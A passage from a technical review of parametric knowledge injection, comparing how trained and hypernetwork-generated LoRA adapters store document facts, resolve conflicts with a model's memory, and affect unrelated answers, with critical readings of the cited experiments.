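Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a problem with the scoring. F1 combines precision, the share of the reply's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

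If the correct answer is "Tamara Drasin", a reply of just those two words gets an F1 score of 1. A ten-word sentence containing both words is also right, but it scores 0.33 because its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2. A model trained on short answers tends to give short ones, which raises its F1 score.

Tang and colleagues instead counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer or an equivalent. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged the replies, and its judgements matched those of human graders on 96.7% of 300 sampled replies. They also removed the worked examples that Su and colleagues had used in some prompts and training strings, since these teach the style of a test along with the facts in a document. With these changes, weights only no longer consistently beat text only, but text plus weights was still the best condition overall.

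The four collections draw on Wikipedia, which was in the models' pre-training data, so a correct answer with only the adapters and no text in the prompt might still come from what the model learned in pre-training. For a cleaner test, Tang and colleagues built News25-QA from news that could not have been in that data. Some of its questions require one fact, and others require combining several from the same article. The test skips the search step and gives the model all the passages of the right article, their adapters, or both.

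One article reports that the singer Tamar Braxton fractured her nose in an accident. Asked what she had fractured, the model said her ankle when it had neither the article nor the adapter, and her nose when it had only the adapter. Some facts reach the weights, but most don't. Qwen2.5 7B answered 69.8% of the questions correctly with only the article in the prompt, 20.3% with only the adapter, and 77.2% with both. The adapter therefore helps when added to the article but is a poor substitute for it.

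### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Tang and colleagues then tested knowledge conflicts with 900 questions from ConFiQA, whose passages contain false facts, such as Kyiv being in South America. They trained the adapters on the falsified passages and, in the conditions with text, also put those passages in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the false answer from the passage.

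| Condition | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Weights only | 4.6 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Text only | 35.2 | 47.9 | 41.3 |
| Text plus weights | 44.2 | 51.7 | 56.0 |

For each model, the difference between any two conditions is statistically significant. All three models followed the passage best with text plus weights, with gains over text only of 9.0, 3.8 and 14.7 points. FastMem's gains on NQ-SWAP were similar, at 3 to 12 points, although the models and scoring differ. Even with text plus weights, Qwen2.5 7B failed to give the passage's answer to 44% of the questions.

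Without the passage in the prompt, the adapters almost never overrode what the model remembered. For Qwen2.5 7B, they added 54 false answers in 900 questions. That is few, given that the adapters had trained on questions about the passage containing the false fact, and some of those questions may have resembled the test question. The model writes its own rewrites and questions for training, so it might have corrected the false fact in them, for example by putting Kyiv back in Europe. Tang and colleagues do not report checking for this.

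When the passage was also in the prompt, the same adapters added 132 false answers, more than twice as many as without it. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the adapter helps the model use the text, since it can supply so few of the answers itself. They don't rule out another explanation, which is that the adapter partly stores facts that the weights-only score misses. Suppose an adapter raises the probability of "South America" from 1% to 20%. Without the passage, the model still answers "Europe", and the weights-only score doesn't change. With the passage in the prompt, the two answers may already be close in probability, so the adapter's effect can be enough to make the model answer "South America".

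### Irrelevant passages

Search programs often return documents that have nothing to do with the question. To test how this affects adapters, Tang and colleagues replaced the third of three retrieved passages with a random one, then the first, then all three. They changed the adapters to match, so in the last case both the prompt and the weights contained only irrelevant material.

When the adapters were used without the text in the prompt, accuracy fell as the passages got worse until it roughly matched the unaided model's, but it fell no further. The irrelevant adapters therefore did no measurable harm on average. Tang and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising and ignoring them. A simpler possibility is that rank-2 adapters trained for a single pass are too weak to disturb answers about other subjects.

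Combining the adapters with the passages in the prompt gave higher accuracy than the passages alone at every level of noise, even when all three passages were random. In that case neither the prompt nor the adapters contained the answer, which counts against the idea that an adapter helps because it has learned the content of its passage. The adapters may make the model less sensitive to irrelevant text, or more likely to answer from memory when the text doesn't help. An adapter trained on almost any document could have either effect.

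### Measuring the change inside the network

Tang and colleagues also looked for the adapters' effect inside the model with a Parametric Knowledge Score. As a token's vector moves up through the layers, each FFN adds something to it. The score measures how much this addition changes the model's prediction of the next word. To get a prediction in the middle of the network, they treat the unfinished vector x as if it had come from the last layer:

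q(x) = softmax( LayerNorm(x) · W_U )

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W_U is the output layer's matrix. For each layer and each token of the reply, they compare the predictions just before and just after the FFN:

score = JSD( q(x before) ‖ q(x after) )

The layer's score is the average over the reply. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

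JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In an invented example with only two possible words, an FFN raises the probability of "Drasin" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of "Malik" from 0.7 to 0.4. The average of the distributions before and after the FFN is 0.45 for "Drasin" and 0.55 for "Malik", and the score is 0.046.

Attaching adapters had inconsistent effects on the early layers but raised the score of the last few layers in all three models, whether or not the passage was in the prompt. Earlier research links late layers to combining information across a text. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that an adapter holds a rough, high-level representation of its passage, which guides how the model uses the text, while the text supplies the details.

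The score can't establish this, because it measures only the size of a change. In the example, an FFN that lowered the probability of "Drasin" from 0.6 to 0.3 would also score 0.046. An adapter could raise the score by the same amount whether it made the model more faithful to the passage, made it less faithful, or made it start its reply with the answer. The two averages also cover different kinds of words if the adapted model gives just a name and the unadapted one writes a full sentence. A comparison with an adapter trained on an unrelated passage would have helped, but Tang and colleagues don't report one.

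Adapters trained on the same article had more similar weights than adapters trained on different articles, so the weights reflect what the adapters were trained on. But for Qwen2.5 1.5B, even adapters from different articles had an average cosine similarity of about 0.65, where 1 means that two adapters point in the same direction, so much of what these adapters have in common is not specific to any one document.

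### Learning the passage or learning to read

The strongest evidence for a passage-specific effect comes from a control adapter. Tang and colleagues pooled the passages and generated questions from a few hundred items and trained one general adapter on them. If document adapters help only by teaching a model to answer questions from a text, the general adapter should help as much. The researchers gave the models the passages known to contain the answers, which removes search errors, and used 300 questions from each of two tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, always with the passages in the prompt.

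| Model and test | Text only | With general adapter | With the passages' own adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HotpotQA | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

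Tang and colleagues conclude that training an adapter on the passage itself gives the model more than practice in answering questions. The results clearly support this for Qwen2.5 7B, the largest model. But the general adapter did better in one of the six comparisons and almost equally well in another. On average it added 6.3 points, compared with 9.6 for the passages' own adapters, so about two-thirds of the benefit was available without training on the passage in question. The remaining third is hard to interpret because the general adapter was also trained on a different amount of text.

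Tang and colleagues' second argument is that adapters trained on questions and answers also help with other tasks. With the passages in the prompt, the adapters raised accuracy at judging claims from the FEVER collection by 5.3 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5 7B, but did not raise it for Qwen2.5 1.5B. They improved slot filling, which means supplying a missing item such as a person's employer, by 2.6 to 5.0 points for all three models. But slot filling is close to question answering, and it was scored by F1, which favours short replies.

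A fairer control is an ordinary adapter trained on the wrong document. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles on Llama 3.1 8B, then swapped them. They tested the model on questions with the article in the prompt and on fill-in-the-blank sentences without it. The blanks covered facts that the training questions had left out, and the sentences took a form that no adapter had seen.

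With the article in the prompt, the model's F1 score was 0.504 without an adapter and 0.822 with an adapter trained on that article. Across collections of 16 or more documents, a randomly chosen adapter trained on another article produced 82% of the improvement from the article's own adapter (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%). On the fill-in-the-blank test, it produced 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So training stored facts from each article, but those facts accounted for little of the improvement when the model could read the article.

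Another adapter was trained on the eight questions and answers about an article, but not on the article. With the text in the prompt, it scored 0.773, close to the score of the adapter trained on the text. On the fill-in-the-blank test, the model recalled less with this adapter than with no adapter.

Pulici and colleagues trained their adapters much more heavily than Su and colleagues did, with about a thousand passes over each string. That much repetition may teach a shared habit more thoroughly than a single pass. Pulici and colleagues also scored the unadapted model in a prompt format it wasn't used to, so some of the gain from any adapter may come from learning the format, and F1 may have rewarded shorter replies here as well. But their training strings have the same structure as Su and colleagues', with the document before the question and answer, and the result is what one would expect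 if training on the answers mostly taught the model to read the passage.

Such comparisons can easily go wrong. The training software initially cut off long strings by default, so for 44% of the articles the adapter's training data contained no answers. Under that setting, adapters trained without the article appeared far better than those trained with it. Correcting the setting reversed the order.

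Merging adapters also loses many of the facts they store. When Pulici and colleagues merged the adapters of 16 or more documents by averaging them, the result kept 87% to 89% of the advantage with the text in the prompt but only 12% to 16% of the advantage without it. One adapter trained on all the documents together kept 94% of the advantage without the text. Parametric RAG normally merges only three adapters and adds them instead of averaging them, so its losses may be smaller. An earlier paper by the same group, *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026), trained adapters on parts of a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It also found that the model could recall facts from the adapters without the text, but that choosing the right adapter from the question alone was difficult.

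The general and swapped adapters were tested only with true passages, none of which contradicted the model's memory, and Tang and colleagues ran ConFiQA only with adapters trained on the falsified passage. The gain of 14.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B could therefore have come about because the adapter partly stored the false fact, helped the model use that particular passage, or gave it a general habit of answering from whatever is in the prompt. Putting the Kyiv passage in the prompt with an adapter trained on another passage would test for the general habit. Using an adapter trained on the true version would then help to separate the effect of knowing the subject from that of storing the false fact.

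*Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) tries to separate learning the task from learning each document's content. It first trains an adapter on the general task, freezes it, and then trains each document's adapter on top, so that the document adapter is less likely to relearn the task. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee a clean separation.

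The answer affects how much time and storage the method needs. Text plus weights gives up Parametric RAG's main saving by putting the passage back in the prompt. In Su and colleagues' timings, Llama 3 8B took 3.03 seconds per question with text only and 3.40 with text plus weights, including the time to merge and load the adapters. At the precision Tang and colleagues used, one adapter for Qwen2.5 1.5B takes up 6.7 megabytes and 900 take up nearly 6 gigabytes, while a 100-word passage fits in a kilobyte. If most of the gain comes from a general habit of reading passages, a service could get it by training and storing a single adapter for all its documents.

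## Adapters generated from a document, and why strong memories survive them

The network that Tan and colleagues trained to produce adapters is a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. Two newer hypernetworks, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, also turn a document into an adapter in a single pass, so the language model's weights change without any fine-tuning at the moment of use. Researchers have tested these generated adapters on knowledge conflicts more closely than trained ones. The generated adapters override weak memories fairly often and strong ones much less often.

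### How a hypernetwork produces an adapter

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The frozen language model reads the document and produces a vector for every token at every layer. The hypernetwork condenses the vectors entering each layer into eight, each of which it turns into one row of A and one column of B. This gives a rank-8 adapter for the second FFN matrix of every layer, and the model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context.

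The hypernetwork learns to do this by reducing the following loss over about 3.2 million texts and questions about them:

loss = KL( P(answer | question, document) ‖ P_adapted(answer | question) )

The first distribution comes from the original model with the document in its prompt, and the second from the adapted model without it. Training took about five days on eight H200 GPUs. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, the developer's own summary, presents this as a one-time training run that replaces separate training for every document.

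Generating a new adapter then takes less than a second. Training one by gradient steps towards the same goal took about 40 seconds when the test question was known in advance, and more than 100 seconds when the system had to write its own questions. On SQuAD, the model with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in the prompt.

Charakorn and colleagues also tried using the adapter with the text in the prompt. On two of three collections of long documents, this did slightly better than the text alone. However, they had cut the text to fit the prompt, so the adapter may have supplied what was missing. They saw no such gain on short passages.

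In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork for the larger Qwen3 8B. They append 148 extra tokens to the document and collect the model's vectors at those tokens from every layer. A small transformer passes information between these vectors, across layers in both directions, and they cut its output into adapter matrices. They first trained the hypernetwork to make adapters that let the model reproduce a text, or complete one whose ending the hypernetwork had not seen. They then trained it on questions and answers.

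On questions about web passages, SHINE's adapters scored an F1 of 55.6 after 0.3 seconds of preparation. Fine-tuning an adapter on each passage took 29.3 seconds and scored 33.0, while putting the passage in the prompt scored 69.4. Liu and colleagues report that SHINE beat several forms of test-time training on SQuAD, scoring 63.6 against 59.4 for the best of them. That comparison gives SHINE an advantage, because the other methods trained a single set of weights on 200 passages.

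*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026), an independent test, also found that Gemma did worse with a generated adapter than with the text itself. On 400 SQuAD questions, it scored 0.755 with the adapter and 0.882 with the passage in its prompt. None of these tests was designed to examine conflicts between the document and the model's memory.

### The override condition

Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, describe a knowledge conflict as a contest between two logits. A logit is a token's score before softmax, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. Let s be the original model's logit for an answer and d the amount by which the adapter changes it. The document's answer beats the memorised one if

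s(document) + d(document) > s(memory) + d(memory)

Moving the adapter's terms to one side gives the override condition:

d(document) − d(memory) > s(memory) − s(document)

The left-hand side is the adapter's shift in favour of the document, and the right-hand side is the unaided model's margin in favour of its memory. The model follows the document only if the shift is larger than the margin.

In an invented example, one document moves the 2028 Olympics from Los Angeles to Berlin, and another moves the French capital from Paris to Lyon. Each adapter raises the score of the document's answer by 2.5 and lowers the score of the memorised answer by 0.5, which shifts the difference between them by 3.

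| Case | Logit, memorised answer | Logit, document's answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympics, no adapter | 12 | 10 | Los Angeles by 2 |
| Olympics, adapter | 11.5 | 12.5 | Berlin by 1 |
| Capital, no adapter | 18 | 11 | Paris by 7 |
| Capital, adapter | 17.5 | 13.5 | Paris by 4 |
| Capital, adapter doubled | 17 | 16 | Paris by 1 |
| Capital, adapter times 2.5 | 16.75 | 17.25 | Lyon by 0.5 |

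The same shift overrides the weak memory but not the strong one. Multiplying the matrix A by some factor multiplies the adapter's correction, B·A·x, by that factor. In the example, any factor above 7/3 gives Lyon the higher logit. In a real network, the change in the logits is only roughly proportional, because the later layers are not linear. Scaling also helps only if the shift already favours the document. If an adapter makes Paris more probable relative to Lyon, doubling the correction will usually strengthen that effect.

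Cheng and colleagues argue that generated adapters fall short because the hypernetwork trains on documents that mostly don't contradict the model, so training doesn't teach it to produce a larger shift for a stronger memory. They first describe the shift as roughly constant across documents, but in their own measurements its standard deviation was 1.6 times its mean. Their explanation needs only the weaker claim that the shift doesn't grow with the memory's margin.

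### Weak and strong memories in KID-Bench

To test this, Cheng and colleagues wrote KID-Bench, a set of 489 questions about short documents. 245 questions concern invented people and companies, and 50 are meant to combine a new fact with a known one. The other 194 contradict something the model knows. These conflicts can be light (for example, the Olympics move to Berlin), medium (the speed of light is 250,000 km/s) or deep (the French capital moves to Lyon).

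A reply counts as correct if it contains the document's answer, even if the reply rejects that answer. With Doc-to-LoRA's adapters and no document in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B was correct on 57.8% of light, 55.7% of medium and 46.4% of deep conflicts. Each group has fewer than 70 questions, and the differences are within the margin of error.

Sorting the questions by the strength of the model's prior memory gives much clearer evidence that strong memories survive. The adapter succeeded on 68% of questions in the quarter with the weakest memories and 16% in the quarter with the strongest. The frequency of the answer's words in ordinary English predicted success much less well, so the important factor is how strongly the model associates the answer with the question.

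On Mistral 7B, success stayed between 55% and 59% across three groups of increasing prior strength, then fell to 19% in the strongest group, which had only 16 questions. Success was therefore lower for strong memories in both models, but only Gemma's results suggest a steady decline.

Cheng and colleagues consider another result their strongest evidence, but it is true by definition. They measured both sides of the override condition for all 194 conflicts in Gemma, and it correctly predicted which of the two answers had the higher logit every time. They calculated the adapter's shift by subtracting the original logits from the adapted ones, so the condition only restates that the document's answer has the higher adapted logit.

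The condition held for 85 of the 194 questions, but the accuracies above imply that about 103 written replies contained the document's answer, so comparing two logits doesn't fully predict what a model writes.

### Making the adapter stronger

If the adapter's shift is too small, the obvious remedy is to enlarge it. *Selective Layer Boosting* does this only in the layers where the adapter is most active. It ranks the layers by the size of A times the size of B, takes the top quarter and multiplies A by 1.75 there. On 30 deep conflicts, this raised accuracy from 23% to 43%. Boosting a random quarter of the layers raised it to only 31%, and boosting the bottom quarter didn't improve it.

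*Conflict-Aware Internalization* first asks the model the question without an adapter. If the reply contains a phrase such as "I don't know", the method uses the generated adapter unchanged. Otherwise, it assumes the model has a memory to override and doubles A in the top third of layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on KID-Bench for Gemma.

| Method | New facts | Combined facts | Light | Medium | Deep |
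|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter as generated | 96.7 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Selective Layer Boosting | 95.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Conflict-Aware Internalization | 97.1 | 64.0 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Document in the prompt, no adapter | 97.6 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |

The conflict-aware method raised accuracy on deep conflicts from 46.4% to 71.0% in Gemma and from 53.6% to 72.5% in Mistral. Qwen's adapters were about a quarter as large as Gemma's in their most active layer, and Qwen needed a factor of 3 to reach 71.0%.

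The conflict-aware method's detection step contributes little, because the model rarely answers that it doesn't know and the boost applies to almost every question. Selective boosting with a factor of 2 and no detection scored 68.1% on Gemma's deep conflicts, so most of the conflict-aware method's lead comes from its stronger boost.

Further boosting gave diminishing returns. Gemma reached 76.8% on deep conflicts at a factor of 3, while Mistral reached the same figure at 2.5 and then fell to 73.9%. Some of the remaining failures may come from adapters that shift the answer in the wrong direction, which scaling would not correct.

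### What boosting costs, and what a plain instruction achieves

A moderate boost only slightly reduced accuracy on questions about the document itself. On 200 SQuAD questions, selective boosting at the usual factor of 1.75 lowered F1 from 70.0 to 69.6. At a factor of 3, F1 fell to 64.2, and to 47.5 when every layer received the boost.

Locality, meaning how well an adapter leaves unrelated answers unchanged, was worse. When Cheng and colleagues tested Gemma on TruthfulQA with adapters made from unrelated documents, its score fell from 31.5% with no adapter to 28.0% with one and to 20.2% with the conflict-aware boost. Mistral's score rose slightly.

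The underlying adapters have this weakness even without a boost. Charakorn and colleagues turned the sentence "You are a useful assistant." into an adapter and asked Gemma SQuAD questions without their passages. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt. With an adapter trained on the same sentence by gradient steps, it scored 0.211. The researchers suggest that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training data contained no other kind.

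Cheng and colleagues solved this by switching the adapter off unless the question and the document share a word of at least four letters. This restored Gemma's TruthfulQA score to 31.2%. The rule misses paraphrases, such as a question about the WHO when the document names the World Health Organization, so they added a list of common abbreviations.

On KID-Bench, the conflict-aware method outperformed putting the document in the prompt on all three kinds of conflict, and selective boosting did so on light and medium ones. But that prompt included no instruction about which source to believe. When Cheng and colleagues added an instruction to trust the document over prior knowledge, Gemma's accuracy on medium and deep conflicts rose from 63.8% to 99.2%, compared with 76.9% for the conflict-aware adapter. On 60 conflicts, Mistral scored 98.3% with only the document in the prompt and 100% with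 the instruction added.

Cheng and colleagues object that a user has to know about the conflict to write the instruction, and has to repeat the instruction for each question. This objection is weak for a system that trusts its documents, because the system can include the same instruction in every prompt. The boosted adapter also assumes that the document is right. Its remaining advantage is that the document takes up no room in the prompt.

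The result for the uninstructed prompt suggests another reason why the original adapters fail. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork learns to imitate the model as it reads the document. On deep conflicts, Gemma gives the document's answer only 63.8% of the time when reading it, so even a perfect imitation would keep many memorised answers. Part of the failure therefore comes from the imitated model, although this can't explain the further drop to 46.4%.

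### Does the account apply to gradient training?

A hypernetwork gets no feedback on the adapter it has just produced. Gradient training does, because the next-token loss is high as long as the model finds the document's answer improbable. This does not mean that the first step is much larger for a strong memory. For a single prediction, a gradient step pushes the two logits by amounts proportional to

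document's answer: up by 1 − P(document)
memorised answer: down by P(memory)

If these are the only two possible answers, both amounts are 0.88 for the Olympics example, where the margin is 2, and 0.999 for the capital, where it is 7. The capital's margin is 3.5 times as large, but the push is only 13% stronger. Gradient training can still overcome the stronger memory by taking more steps. If each step moved the logits by half of these amounts, Berlin would overtake Los Angeles at the third step and Lyon would overtake Paris at the eighth.

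Real training changes weights instead of logits, and it trains on the wording of the passage, so its effect may not carry over to the question. Still, the example suggests that strong memories should survive brief training but not longer training. This may help explain why the adapters that Tang and colleagues trained for a single pass almost never changed the model's answers when the text was not in the prompt. FastMem trains for 10 to 50 passes, but its penalty limits how far the new predictions can move from the old ones.

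Cheng and colleagues also trained a separate adapter on each deep-conflict document for 200 steps, which took about a minute per document. Without the document in the prompt, accuracy was 82.6% for Gemma, 85.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Mistral. Gemma and Qwen scored 11 to 14 points higher than with the conflict-aware method, so changing the weights can override a strong memory. Cheng and colleagues report a sample of 20 questions, but 82.6% is not a possible score on 20 questions and would fit 57 correct out of the full 69.

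Longer training caused overfitting. On a quarter of the Mistral items, the model produced output such as "the the the" or repeated the document's stock phrases. Three runs with different random seeds scored 85.5%, 60.9% and 68.1%. Cheng and colleagues don't break down these results by prior strength, so the results don't show whether the strongest memories still survived most often.

An adapter's size is a poor guide to its effect. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and trained adapters for the same SQuAD passages. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters were more than five times as large as adapters trained to predict the passage, and SHINE's were about 25 times as large. But if the passage says Lyon and the model remembers Paris, the outcome depends on how much of the adapter's change favours Lyon over Paris, which may be little even when the adapter is large.

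Much of a generated adapter can be the same for every document. The average cosine similarity between adapters for different passages was 0.89 for SHINE and 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA, compared with less than 0.03 for trained adapters. Tang and colleagues found much higher similarities among trained adapters for one model, so this varies with the training method. Boosting a generated adapter also boosts whatever it shares with the others, which could contribute to the harm on unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues did not test conflicts, but the adapters differ enough that we shouldn't assume one boost factor would suit both kinds.

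### When memory, prompt and adapter all disagree

Cheng and colleagues put the document either in the prompt or in the weights. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used both at once. They chose questions that Qwen3 8B could answer correctly unaided, and another model wrote two statements for each, giving different false answers. One statement went into the prompt, and SHINE turned the other into an adapter. For example, the model's unaided answer might be Paris, the answer in the prompt Lyon and the answer in the adapter Marseille.

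This test set, TRCBench, contains 3,268 items. The table shows which source the model's answers followed. Zheng and colleagues measured prior strength on the first token of the model's unaided answer.

| Source of the answer | Share of items | Mean prior strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 57.10% | 0.842 |
| Adapter | 27.20% | 0.885 |
| Memory | 8.75% | 0.962 |
| None of the three | 6.95% | 0.894 |

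The model answered from memory more often when the memory was strong, as the override condition predicts. The low overall share of such answers doesn't show that SHINE's adapters alone would usually override memory, because the prompt also contradicted it.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model preferred the prompt because the statements there happened to be more convincing. They swapped the two statements in every item, and the number of answers that came from the prompt hardly changed, from 1,866 to 1,786. Where the model had followed the prompt before the swap, it did so again in 71% of cases, although the prompt now made a different claim. In 22% it stayed with the original claim, which was now in the adapter.

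When the model had first followed the adapter, the result was more even, with the model following the adapter again in 46% of cases and staying with the original claim in 40%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that where a claim appears matters more than its content. This is clearly true of the prompt, but for the adapter the content mattered almost as much.

They also examined how each source changes the model's internal state. They took the vector at the last token of the prompt, with and without a conflicting statement, and split the difference into a part parallel to the original vector and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part to an undisturbed run made the adapter's answer much more probable, while adding the parallel part had little effect. They infer that an adapter moves the model's state in a new direction rather than just strengthening what is already there. But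 the parallel part covers only one direction out of thousands, so it would be surprising if it contained most of the effect.

The steering experiment is more informative. Zheng and colleagues averaged the perpendicular components over 1,000 items to get one vector for the adapter and one for the prompt. On 100 new items, adding a multiple of the adapter's vector to the model's state moved probability from the prompt's answer to the adapter's, and adding a multiple of the prompt's vector did the reverse. An average over 1,000 unrelated facts can hardly contain the answer to a new question, so the vectors seem to control which source the model follows. This makes it more plausible that an adapter can change how a model uses its passage without storing the relevant fact.

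### Combining facts from different sources

A user may also need an answer that combines the document with something the model already knows. Zheng and colleagues tested this with chains of two facts from different sources. In an invented example, an adapter holds the fact that Zorva works for Brint, the prompt contains the fact that Brint is based in Olmar, and the model is asked where Zorva's employer is based.

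A model could answer "Olmar" just because it is the only place mentioned, so the researchers added a second chain of the same form, in which Quell works for Dask and Dask is based in Pirren. The model now has to link the facts to choose between Olmar and Pirren. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, with the two-chain figures averaged over questions about both chains.

| First fact | Second fact | One chain | Two chains |
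|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Prompt | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Prompt | Memory | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Memory | Adapter | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Adapter | Memory | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3 | 14.7 |

The model combined its memory with the prompt fairly well but rarely combined either with the adapter. The fall from 96.4% to 1.7% shows how misleading the single-chain score was. Chains of three facts, one from each source, failed in the same way. With a second chain present, the model chose the two possible final answers about equally often, regardless of which chain the question was about.

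When the adapter supplied the first fact and the model's memory supplied the second, the model usually stopped after one step and named an employer. With two chains, it named the right employer and the wrong one about equally often. The adapter had made both employers' names available without tying each to the right person.

Derehag found a similar fault in Doc-to-LoRA. When the model answered a question correctly with the passage in its prompt but wrongly with the adapter, 46% of the wrong answers matched the answer to another question about the same passage. The share was 10% for a model with neither the passage nor the adapter. Boosting such an adapter could strengthen a wrong answer as easily as the right one.

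These mistakes get worse when a system uses several documents. Derehag added together the adapters for eight documents, only one of which contained the answer. Gemma's F1 score fell from 0.740 with the relevant adapter alone to 0.198 with all eight. Shrinking each adapter before adding them raised the score only to 0.301. With all eight documents in the prompt instead, the score was 0.870.

Derehag also tried fitting an adapter to each passage with ten gradient steps on generated questions. Answers that those questions covered became almost as accurate as with the passage in the prompt, but answers they didn't cover became less accurate, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 64 did not reliably help.

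## Single facts: lower loss without recall, and damage to other answers

In most of the experiments so far, the update had to override something the model had already learned. A simpler test uses a fact that is new to the model. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, trained models on one sentence stating an invented access code, removed the sentence and asked for the code. Training lowered the loss on both the sentence and the code, but the models never produced the code. With more training, the smallest model produced most of the codes but then failed almost every unrelated question.

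### One sentence and one training step

The sentences pair made-up names with made-up codes, such as lixume-235 for "novari-archive", so pre-training can't supply the answer. Song and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a rank-8 LoRA adapter and took one gradient step on a sentence. They then asked for its code directly, in different words and after a delay. A reply counted as correct if its first line contained the code.

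| Model | Change in loss, sentence | Change in loss, code | Codes recalled, each kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −1.15 | −0.67 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.22 | −0.53 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.97 | −0.50 | 0 of 48 |

Repeating the test on the 1.7B model with two other random seeds also gave no recall. With 24 user preferences and 24 procedures, the loss also fell, but the model's behaviour never changed as it should have. The procedures are weaker evidence, because this model followed them only 17% to 58% of the time even with the instruction in its prompt.

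### How an answer can become likelier and never appear

The loss on a code measures how well the model predicts each piece when given the correct earlier pieces, whereas in a free answer the model has to generate every piece itself. In these tests it always wrote the most probable token (greedy decoding).

Suppose the code is nexil-774 and the model handles it as three tokens. The probabilities are invented.

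| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "nex" | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| "il-" | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "774" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole code | 0.00002 | 0.00024 |

The code has become twelve times as likely, and its loss has fallen by about 2.5. But suppose the model's most likely first token is "123", with a probability of 0.40 before training and 0.38 after. Greedy decoding still starts with "123", so the improved probabilities for "il-" and "774" don't affect the output. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities would hardly help, since the full code would appear about once in 4,200 attempts.

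The real case looks similar. Training on the sentence about nexil-774 reduced the loss on the code from 5.29 to 4.70, which makes the code about 1.8 times as likely if the figure is for the whole code. But the model answered "1234567890". It gave the same answer for another code, virex-188, even though that code already ranked first among the candidates that Song and colleagues compared.

Training for more than a single step does not necessarily produce recall. In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only the last FFN, as FastMem does, on statements such as "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483". They stopped when the loss on every token was below 0.1 or after 256 steps. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, so a model that reached the threshold could almost recite the statement. Without the text, Qwen3.5 models with 4,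 9 and 27 billion weights correctly answered only 6.1%, 4.6% and 1.5% of the questions about it.

This is the closest test to a weights-only version of FastMem, although it uses newer models, larger steps and no KL penalty. It suggests that the last FFN can learn a sentence's wording without the model being able to use the fact to answer a question.

Wang and colleagues improved recall by giving each statement a random label. They trained the model to produce the statement after its label, and again after a sentence explaining that the statement belonged to the conversation. They later prompted the model with the label and an instruction to use what it had learned. With the best of three prompts, recall rose to 60.4%, 40.1% and 75.6%. Training with the label alone hardly helped, and neither did ordinary training followed by a general instruction to recall earlier text.

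The extra training text accounts for some of the gain. When Wang and colleagues kept the new training but asked the bare question, recall was still between 18% and 33%. A model seems to use a fact more easily after training on it in more than one setting, as with the rewritten documents in Parametric RAG.

### What stronger training does to other answers

Song and colleagues varied the adapter's rank and the number of training steps on the 1.7B model. They also asked it 144 unrelated questions, whose answers should have stayed the same.

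| Rank | Steps | Direct recall | Paraphrased recall | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 97.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 16 | 72.9% | 54.2% | 9.7% |
| 32 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 32 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

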